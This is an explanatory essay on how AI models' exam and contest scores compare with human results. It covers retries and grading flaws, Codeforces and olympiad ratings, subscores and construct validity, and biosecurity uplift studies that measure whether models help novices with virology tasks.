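- **Prompts:** some of the worked examples were almost identical to the question being asked and included the solution. Errors in the code also garbled some prompts.
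- **Questions:** ten could not be solved from the information given. If a test of 288 questions contains ten like that, no honest score can be above 96.5%.

The loop alone can produce a nearly perfect score. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one correct answer in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 58% of the time would score 98.7% with up to five tries per question, provided that a grader tells it when an answer is right. A student allowed to retry each wrong answer would also do very well. If the grader accepts one in five wrong answers, the model's reported score rises to 99.6%, but only about 87% of its answers are correct.

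Chowdhuri and colleagues repeated the test without special prompting and had people check the answers. Of the first 96 questions, about 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Counting all of the rest as correct would raise the score to only 68%, well below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same method. Chowdhuri and colleagues had not finished or double-checked their grading, and the 58% has a sampling error of about ten points either way, but it is still much better evidence of what GPT-4 could do than the 100% figure.

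Iddo Drori, the researcher who had posted the paper, withdrew it on 24 June after nine days, saying he had not received permission to release the data. Three of his co-authors, all MIT professors, said he had posted it without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed correcting. Their statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." iSchools' *News Feature* (2023) adds that MIT instructors had not given permission to use their course materials.

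The professors were right about GPT-4, but we can infer little about later models from their sentence. A 2026 MIT report found that AI can now credibly complete most undergraduate assignments, according to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*. That finding isn't a graded score on the 2023 questions, so it doesn't show that the withdrawn paper was right.

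### Attempts, time, tools and help

Extra attempts aren't always unfair, because some human contests allow them. The IOI, for example, allows 50 submissions per problem. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a team that eventually solves a problem gets a 20-minute penalty for each earlier wrong submission (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). Nine failures before a success would add three hours. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so leaving out the penalty can make it look much stronger than a human team with the same record.

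Written exams give no such feedback. A model may write many drafts, as a person may, but it has to choose one without seeing the answer key. The Nvidia system followed this rule at the IMO. For each problem, it wrote 384 proofs in the first round and up to 192 revisions in each of up to seven later rounds, for a maximum of 1,728 proofs. It then used its own graders to choose the one proof it submitted.

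The system also kept to the contest's time limit of four and a half hours for each day's three problems. All six of its submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes of the start of their session. This took about 1,464 hours of computing time, spread across many Nvidia GB200 chips. When Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue past the deadline, it found a better proof for the sixth problem after more than eight hours. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave the new proof 4 points out of 7, which would have raised the total from 30 to 33.

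Tools can matter as much as the model. The Nvidia system had no internet access and no software for checking formal proofs. *AutoFyn Technical Report* reports tests that kept each model fixed and changed only the harness, the software that prompts a model, runs its tools and stores its work. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points on the 2026 IMO problems in its provider's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points. AutoFyn's developers had an interest in large gains, but they applied the same grading standard to both harnesses. The score of 32.0 is therefore a result for GLM 5.2 and AutoFyn together.

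Testers can easily overlook human help because they often don't think of it as help. Someone who tells the model that its answer is wrong, suggests a method or picks the best of several answers is doing part of the model's work. Testers can avoid this by finalizing the instructions before the exam starts and letting the model work alone until it submits.

The last check is whether the published score is an average or the best of several runs. Grok 3 averaged 2.0 points on the first USAMO problem, although one of its four attempts got the full 7. A chart of best attempts would show the problem as solved. The effect is smaller on a whole exam. If a model's bar exam total averaged 287.6, the estimated mean for first-time candidates, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the best of five runs would average about 11.6 points higher, moving the model from the 50th percentile to the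 63rd. Human candidates can retake the exam too, but the published score distributions count every sitting, not just each person's best.

### Two Codeforces ratings for GPT-4

OpenAI calculated GPT-4's 2023 Codeforces rating of 392 using a strict averaging method but a generous ten attempts at each problem. After each simulated contest, OpenAI recalculated the rating repeatedly, as if the model kept entering contests and performing identically, until the rating stopped changing. An Elo rating rises when a competitor does better than expected at that rating and falls when it does worse, so it settles where expected and actual performance match.

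In about half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and its rating kept falling until it reached zero. Those runs add nothing to the average of 392, so the other half must have averaged about 784. GPT-4 could therefore compete, though weakly, in some contests but solved nothing in others, and hardly any single run would have ended with a rating near 392.

A Codeforces user got a similar number by entering the model in live contests. cf_chat_gpt (2023), in *GPT-4 Rating*, reported a maximum rating of 797 after nine rated contests, the first three with older models. The account solved six problems, four of them in the site's easiest division. Another nine programs passed the first tests but were too slow.

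The user asked for four or five retries per problem on average, fewer than OpenAI's ten, but intervened in each one. They told the model about compilation errors and wrong outputs, asked for faster code or another programming language, and sometimes told it to use brute force or dynamic programming (building a solution from smaller subproblems). The user said they gave GPT-4 no solution hints, but choosing a technique is often a large part of solving a contest problem.

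A rating of 797 is at about the 14th percentile of active Codeforces users and 392 is at about the 2nd, by the bell-curve method used earlier. The match between 797 and the 784 for OpenAI's successful runs is probably a coincidence, because a live rating depends on the account's earlier contests and the user reported the account's peak rating. The 392 is the better estimate of how GPT-4 performed on its own. The 797 is a rough estimate of what a patient user could get from GPT-4, but it is weak evidence even for that because it reflects a mixture of models and a small number of solved problems.

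### What "the same conditions" can mean for a machine

Some exam rules can apply to a machine unchanged. It can get the same questions, submit the same number of answers, work without outside help and stop at the same time. Other rules lose their purpose. A time limit makes people choose what to work on, but a developer can run hundreds of copies of a model in parallel. The Nvidia system used 1,464 chip-hours, which is 61 days of work for a single chip.

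A ban on notes is just as hard to apply to a model. Bordt and von Luxburg's students could bring one handwritten sheet to their exam. ChatGPT had no sheet, but it had probably been trained on many solved exercises of the same kind. Examiners can't remove that material from a model for an exam, and people also use what they have memorized.

Equal cost, like equal time, doesn't work well as a rule for comparison. Petrov and colleagues paid $0.91 to run the updated DeepSeek-R1 on all six problems four times, and $228.15 to do the same with o1-pro, which got less than a tenth as many points. A spending limit would reflect each company's prices more than its model's ability. It would also be unclear how to calculate the cost of a human contestant, whose years of training cost far more than the day of the exam.

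The best conditions therefore depend on the claim. The average of single attempts with ordinary settings is the most useful result for someone deciding whether to use a model. Someone who wants to know what a model can do at its best should allow more time, tools and attempts, and report what they cost. A percentile is a claim about how the model would have ranked in the exam, so the model should follow every rule that a machine can follow, including the deadline. By that standard the Nvidia system's score at the 2026 IMO is 30, even though the 33 it might have scored a few hours later is a better guide to its ability.

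## Looking beneath the total score

The Nvidia system's 30 points at the 2026 IMO came mostly from four complete proofs. A student could also score 30 by earning five of the seven points on every problem, without completing any proof.

A total score hides less about a person than about a language model, because people's abilities on an exam tend to rise together. Candidates who have studied hard and reason well usually do better on most topics, so an examiner can leave one out and still guess fairly well how they would have done on it. A language model may have read thousands of worked examples on one topic and very few on another, and it may handle text much better than images. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the written half.

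Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It could have answered 54 of 60 questions of one kind (90%) and 16 of 40 questions of another (40%). Someone whose work resembles the second kind should expect the model to be right 40% of the time, not 70%.

A reader with the detailed results should start with the parts that the exam board scores separately, since they may have their own percentiles. The reader can then split the results by topic, question type (with or without images, for example) and difficulty, preferably judged by how people perform, and finally check how consistently the model gets the same question right over repeated attempts. Human results on the same questions help at each step, because a topic that is hard for everyone isn't a special weakness of the model.

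Each split also leaves fewer questions in each group, which makes the results less certain:

standard error of a subscore = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. At 70% correct, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 questions and 14.5 points with ten. If a model is equally good at ten topics and the test has ten questions on each, its lowest topic score would typically be only 40% or 50% by chance alone.

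### Two contests with 25 questions each

GPT-4's results on two US mathematics contests show how misleading a short test can be. The AMC 10 is for students up to tenth grade and the AMC 12 for students up to twelfth. Each has 25 questions with five answer choices, and a student gets 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer. OpenAI published these results:

| Model | AMC 10 (of 150) | AMC 12 (of 150) |
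|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 (6th–12th percentile) | 60 (45th–66th) |
| GPT-4 without image input | 36 (10th–19th) | 48 (19th–40th) |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (4th–8th) |

GPT-4 seems to have placed near the bottom on the AMC 10 and near the middle on the AMC 12, which covers more advanced mathematics, but the difference could be due to chance. All of the models' scores are multiples of 6, which suggests that they left no blanks. If so, GPT-4 got 5 questions right on the AMC 10 and 10 on the AMC 12. If it had a 30% chance on every question in both contests, its results would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The 95% intervals for its accuracy, roughly 7% to 41% on the AMC 10 and 21% to 61% on the AMC 12, overlap widely.

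The percentiles exaggerate these small differences. Image input raised GPT-4's AMC 12 score by the equivalent of two questions, enough to move it from the 19th–40th percentile to the 45th–66th. On the AMC 10, image input lowered its score by the equivalent of one question, which put GPT-4 below its predecessor. Neither result is good evidence of how much images help or how the models differ.

GPT-4 answered 15 of the 50 questions correctly across the two contests, or 30%, with an interval of 18% to 45%. Guessing would get 20% right on average. GPT-4 was therefore poor at these problems, but its AMC 10 percentile also reflects bad tactics, since a blank paper would have scored 37.5 points.

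### Programming problems by difficulty and topic

A larger set of questions allows finer splits. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI, university contests and similar competitions. Medallists from international contests labelled the problems by topic, because Codeforces users write the labels on that site, which include mistakes and deliberate jokes.

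Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as competitors, so the Elo formula used earlier to compare o1 with GPT-4o also gives the chance of solving a problem:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

Here d is the problem's rating and r is the solver's, and the chance is 50% when the two are equal. Zheng and colleagues estimated r by combining the fit to a model's successes and failures with a starting assumption that ratings follow a bell curve. This assumption keeps the estimate finite even for a model that solves nothing.

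The adjustment for difficulty can reverse a comparison between topics. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which is o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, solved 75% of the problems on "two pointers" (a way of scanning a list from two positions) and 37% of those on segment trees (a structure for answering questions about ranges of data). The average ratings of these problems were 1777 and 2629. If every problem in a topic had the average rating, the formula would give:

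- two pointers: 1777 + 400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) = 1968
- segment trees: 2629 + 400 × log₁₀(0.37 / 0.63) = 2537

The full calculation gives 1923 and 2495. The model was much stronger on segment trees, although its solve rate on them was only half as high.

Zheng and colleagues call problems rated up to 2000 easy, those between 2000 and 3000 medium, and those above 3000 hard. Their percentile column counts from the top, so the best model's 1.5% means it is in the top 1.5%. The table below converts these figures to the usual percentiles, where higher is better.

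| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 | 98.5th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 | 97.7th |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 | 95th |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 | 82nd |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 | 17th |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini have almost the same average over the easy and medium problems (47.9% and 47.2%), but Gemini's rating is 215 points higher because it solved more of the medium ones.

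The ratings predict the zeros in the hard column, which attracted the most attention. A person rated 2116 has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and less on anything harder. On the other two columns, o4-mini-high solved 53.5% of the medium problems and 83.1% of the easy ones. A person with the same rating would be expected to get those results on problems rated about 2090, at the very bottom of the medium range, and about 1840, near the top of the easy range. Unless the problems cluster around those two ratings, o4-mini-high solved more medium problems than such a person would, and failed more easy ones.

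Its results also varied widely by topic. It performed above grandmaster level (a rating of 2400) on combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees, but at only about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program must exchange messages with the judge. The set contains only 21 interactive problems, so the 1500 rating is rough, but a gap of about 1,000 points is too large to dismiss as luck. Most models fell below 1500 on game theory and on problems that depend on spotting an unusual idea. Zheng and colleagues found that people's ratings varied less between topics.

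To see why models fail, the medallists compared 125 rejected programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than people in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in turning algorithms into code. It also failed the examples printed in the problem 45 more times. Unlike people, o3-mini couldn't run its programs on those examples before submitting them.

This restriction is one reason Zheng and colleagues' ratings are lower than developers'. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, with several attempts per problem and a terminal in which the model could run code. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini-high at 2116, with one attempt and no tools. At the medium setting, o4-mini's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, still almost 400 points below OpenAI's figure. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to tools.

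Other differences could explain part of the gap. Switching from the medium to the high setting added 323 points on a single attempt, so the comparison is unfair if OpenAI used the high setting. Zheng and colleagues also estimate that some developers add 200 to 300 points by treating a model's typing time as zero. Tools may therefore account for much less than 400 points.

Newer models have far higher ratings on the same test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a rating of 2887 for that model, compared with 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2393 for GPT-5.2. A model rated 2887 has about a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so the zero scores of 2025 no longer describe the best systems. In September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reported that GLM 5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro's problems with one attempt each.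 This is again a single total, so it could conceal a weak result on the hard problems.

The same paper has better evidence on very difficult problems. A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, above the gold cutoff of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27. It followed the contestants' limits on time and submissions and had no internet access, though the organisers didn't supervise the run. Retries raised scores here too. A general version of the model averaged 304 points on the 2025 problems with one attempt at each, and 502 after five rounds of ten submissions, with scores from earlier rounds available to it.

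Progress on hard problems can look like a new kind of ability when it isn't. Suppose an easy, a medium and a hard task have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 on a log-odds scale, and a model's ability rises from 0 to 2 and then to 4. The first rise increases the model's chance of success by 10 percentage points on the easy task, 38 on the medium one and 38 on the hard one. The second increases it by about 2, 10 and 38. The second rise helps mostly on the hard task only because the model had little left to gain on the others.

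In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this effect explains most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks in one large set of results. They then looked for any remaining shift in LiveCodeBench, an earlier test with a similar name, using 66 models and 1,055 problems. Models released since September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with the 18% or so predicted from their results on easy and medium ones. The extra gain is real but modest, and they claim it only for competitive programming.

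### What people and models find hard

A model can also reach a high total by answering a different set of questions correctly than a person would. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, using Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 multiple-choice questions to 12 configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral and an expert prompt. The best configuration answered 795 (94.8%) correctly.

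For each question, they compared the share of human candidates who got it right with the share of the 12 configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45), where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models.

The correlation between which questions models and people find hard would fall well short of 1 even if models were simply stronger test-takers. All 12 configurations correctly answered 668 of the 828 questions with complete data, so those questions tie as the easiest for models, even if their difficulty varies for people. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated models that found the same questions hard as people did but had the same advantage over people on every question. The expected correlation was 0.63 (0.59 to 0.66). These ties and the small number of configurations can explain the drop from 1 to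 0.63, but not the further drop to the observed 0.40.

A person who scores 94.8% has probably missed mostly the hardest questions, while a model with the same score has missed more questions that many people find easy. The size of this difference is uncertain. The 12 configurations all came from two companies, ran once each, and missed only 160 different questions between them. The simulation also rules out only one simple account of a shared order of difficulty. Still, the correlation stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 when García-Hidalgo and colleagues changed which configurations they counted.

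They also checked whether the models could have relied on superficial clues. Always choosing the longest answer scores 34.6% on these exams, compared with 25% for guessing, and a program using 11 such clues did no better. The models weren't clearly more accurate on questions where the clues pointed to the right answer. When the models were wrong, they chose the most popular human mistake about as often as its general popularity would predict.

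The models did clearly worse on questions with images. In the medical exam, where they saw the images, their odds of a correct answer were about a third of their odds on other questions. A model that got 95% of the other questions right would get roughly 86% of these right. In nursing and pharmacy, the testers didn't supply the images, and the odds fell to about a ninth, or roughly 68% for the same model. Those 34 questions are poor evidence of how well the models interpret images, and they probably make the 94.8% slightly too low as a measure of what the best configuration could do. Only 58 of the 839 questions had images, so failing all of them would have lowered the total score by about seven points.

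Earlier testers left image questions out of the headline score. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT in Navigating the Spanish Medical Residency Entrance* reports that GPT-4 got 86.8% on 182 text questions from the 2022 medical exam. On the 23 image questions, it got 13.0% in Spanish and 26.1% in English, no better than guessing. Across both sets in Spanish, it got 161 of 205, or 78.5%.

### Right once or right every time

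A model can score 90% by always solving the same 90% of the questions or by solving every question nine times out of ten. Testers have to repeat the questions to tell these cases apart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeats 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout.

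Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each question, without tools. They then calculated the chance that four runs drawn at random from the six would all be correct:

chance that all four are correct = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct runs, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. With five correct runs, the result is 5/15, or one third. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right scores only 0.33.

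The top five models got 96% to 98% on single tries, and each solved every family at least once. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model got about 19%, although it solved nearly every family at least once.

The 85.8% is higher than random slips would produce. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on every try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top models' mistakes must therefore cluster in a few families, with almost perfect results elsewhere. Asking such a model the same question again is a weak check, because it may well repeat its mistake. Finding out in advance which kinds of task it fails is more useful.

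Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions had images. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since newer models may share the weaknesses of older ones.

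The results also don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each original question, with an average accuracy of 90.8%, below the top models' single-try scores. That figure favours people, because Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three of the four got right, which raised the average from 80.3%. All four people were right on only 63% of the remaining original questions. Nobody gave the same person four tries at four variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

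Stricter marking can also separate models with similar totals. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026 benchmark paper) reports results on 615 business questions under a standard rule and a stricter "Complete Answer" rule. GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by 84.9% to 80.7% under the standard rule, and by 46.5% to 32.4% under the stricter one. A user who needs every part of an answer to be right would notice a much larger improvement than the standard scores show.

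### Do human exams measure the same thing in a model?

Uneven profiles support a broader objection about construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the linguist Emily Bender's point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots. Lawyers don't answer bar exam questions at work, but people who can answer them have usually developed reasoning skills that lawyers need. A model has seen so many similar questions that it may answer them with much shallower reasoning, so the same score doesn't necessarily indicate the same skills. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the bar exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is what models are best at. They would rather test models on real tasks and study professionals who use models.

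García-Hidalgo and colleagues use a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane that separates the steps from a score to a decision. Before anyone can base a decision on a score, the answers must be marked correctly, the result must hold for other questions and occasions, and it must carry over to performance outside the exam. The marking behind their 94.8% is sound, but one run on one year's exams is limited evidence for other occasions, and they didn't test clinical work. The objection is strongest at the step from exam to work, where a human candidate's score and a model's may mean different things.

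Narayanan and Kapoor go further and conclude that exam results reveal very little about how a model will handle real problems. But models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, which would be unlikely if each score reflected only familiarity with one kind of exam. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a corresponding share of 79.4%. A model's score on one test is therefore a useful guide to how it will compare with other models on many others.

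These correlations are high partly because the sample includes both weak and strong models, and newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. The correlations could be lower among the best models alone. They are also low for some pairs of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, though it included pairs of tests with scores from as few as five models.

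The correlations also don't show that a model has a human-like pattern of strengths and weaknesses. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on images than on text, the two scores would correlate perfectly across models, even though every model was much worse with images. An exam result is therefore better evidence of how models rank against each other than of whether a model can do what a person with the same score can do.

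The computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned against the opposite error in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), written before GPT-4 came out. He argued that researchers who want to resist hype often cite the failures of older or weaker systems as if they applied to the best current ones. In his view, this misleads readers about what the technology can do and leaves society less prepared for its effects. Quoting the zero on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems today without giving its date would be the same mistake.

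Construct validity is also a problem for low scores. A person who couldn't count the mugs in a picture would be unlikely to do well at a mathematics olympiad, but a model may do well at the olympiad and still miscount the mugs. The miscount is good evidence that the model can't be trusted to count objects in images, but it doesn't reveal much about the model's mathematics.

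## Using human comparisons in risk assessment

Inferring practical ability from exam scores matters most when a developer has to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so developers and government AI institutes ask models questions about laboratory work and compare their scores with those of experts. The comparison helps them decide whether a model is near a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said it will require extra safeguards.

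Low scores used to help companies rule out many of these risks. A model that did worse than biologists on laboratory problems, for example, was unlikely to guide a beginner through them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that models now outperform experts on most biology tests. But a high score doesn't prove that a risk exists, because a model can answer test questions correctly and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

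### Thresholds defined by people's abilities

Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by the people a model could help or replace. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

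Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations got direct access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used on the previous version. Anthropic made a similar split in November, when *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited biomedical research organisations to apply for the less restricted model.

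Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with its own researchers and engineers to assess the risk that AI could automate AI research. It judged the model to be well below them and continued to rate this risk as low. Its staff are a sensible reference population for this risk because they do the work the model would have to take over.

The two weapons thresholds call for different evidence. CB-1 is about beginners, so the best test compares beginners who have the model with beginners who don't. For CB-2, the comparison should be with the best specialists. A percentile among ordinary virologists is only indirect evidence for either. Thresholds can also change between models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may mean something different in September than it did in the spring.

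Some reports compare a model only with other models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for the model Beam on 107 text-only virology questions and places it "among the highest-performing models". That ranking alone doesn't show whether Beam is better than a virologist. Beam's developers clearly state that the test doesn't measure success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's performance.

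### The virologists that o3 outperformed

Beam's questions came from a newer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025. The original has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the 81st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th.

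The article doesn't give the number of experts o3 was compared with. SecureBio reports that 68 experts contributed questions, but they are not the comparison group. If the three percentiles (94%, 81% and 75% after rounding) are simple shares of the same group, that group must have had 16, 32, 36 or at least 48 people. With 36 experts, o3 would have beaten 34, and the 95% interval for its percentile would run from the 81st to the 99th.

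"Expert" may also cover a wide range of experience. SecureBio recruited question writers with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and their average was almost six years. If the test takers came from the same pool, some were probably still doctoral students.

SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the areas where that person claimed expertise, then compared o3 with each of them on the same questions. The 94% figure is based on these matched questions, but the 43.8% is o3's score on the whole test, so it isn't strictly comparable with the experts' 22.1%. Matching the questions to expertise favours the experts, who would probably have done worse on virology questions chosen at random.

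The percentile also depends on how many questions each expert answered. Suppose the model has a 43.8% chance of answering each question correctly and every expert has a 22.1% chance. With ten questions per expert, the model would outscore about 79% of them. With thirty, it would outscore about 95%. The model is better than every expert in both cases, but on a shorter test more experts would tie or beat it by chance. SecureBio's article doesn't give the number of questions in each expert's set.

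*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on colleagues is fair for measuring individuals, but virologists solve many problems by consulting each other. A virologist writing for SecureBio recalls asking several colleagues for advice when experiments ran into trouble. The 94% therefore describes virologists working alone, who probably do worse than those in a working laboratory.

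The scoring rule stretches the gap between the model and the experts. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and a test-taker has to pick out all the correct ones to get any credit. With six independent statements per question:

- right on 78% of statements: 0.78⁶ = 22% of questions fully correct
- right on 87% of statements: 0.87⁶ = 43% of questions fully correct

A nine-point advantage on single statements thus becomes a score almost twice as high. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions. That fairly describes the scores, but it doesn't mean that o3 knew twice as much.

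An easier answer format can hide a difference between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI first tested o3 on an early version of the virology test, in which each question had a single correct choice. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at virology. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The revision lowered both scores but revealed progress that OpenAI's version had missed, perhaps because the easier version was saturated.

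Virologists got only 22% on questions written by virologists. Each official answer is one that a few experts agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individuals are worse at finding this consensus than it had expected, while models have absorbed it from many scattered sources. Some official answers may also be wrong, since SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. Such errors would make the absolute scores less reliable, but they would explain o3's lead only if o3 tended to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

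Memorized answers are also an unlikely explanation. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. Zhang, Knight and colleagues used eight tests, and SecureBio's is not one of the two they name as having publicly released answers.

SecureBio also considers the objection that asking such detailed questions already takes a good deal of expertise. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where an expert's help is needed. That is plausible, but testing models alone can't establish it; researchers have to give the models to beginners and see how far they get.

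### Beginners with and without a model

Experiments of this kind, called uplift studies, compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran one entirely on computers in 2025. Ten people without science backgrounds worked through the written tests over two months, alternating between questions where they could use several models and questions where they had only the ordinary internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, attempted longer coding tasks.

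On the virology test, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with the models, above the experts' 22.2%. They also beat the experts on a similar test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower on one about molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%. The experts had at most half an hour per question, so any novice who took longer had an advantage that didn't come from the models. All three results are based on the same ten novices.

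The paper's headline, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", needs correcting. The 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and odds grow faster than probabilities. Novices without models answered about 5% correctly:

- odds without models: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- odds with models: 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219
- accuracy with models: 0.219 / 1.219 = 18%

Zhang, Knight and colleagues give the adjusted accuracy as just over 17%, about 3.4 times the starting level, which is still a large effect. But on most of the tests, models working alone beat novices using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the novices' score, so the novices often failed to get the best answer from a model or didn't trust it when they did.

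Laboratory work was much harder than desk work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

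Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with models either doubling or halving a beginner's chance of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The result is more informative in percentage points. The difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. That 15-point gap is well outside the interval, so the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give beginners like these the large advantage many specialists expected, at least within eight weeks.

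Smaller benefits are likely. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models got that far. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with models as without (0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should count for less than the planned comparison.

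Participants' habits offer some clues to why models with such strong test scores helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. About 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although most questions on the virology test include one. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner, unlike an expert writing a test question, often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next.

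A later correction weakened the case that hands-on skill was the main barrier, which many readers thought the trial had proved. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of the people who could have succeeded did.

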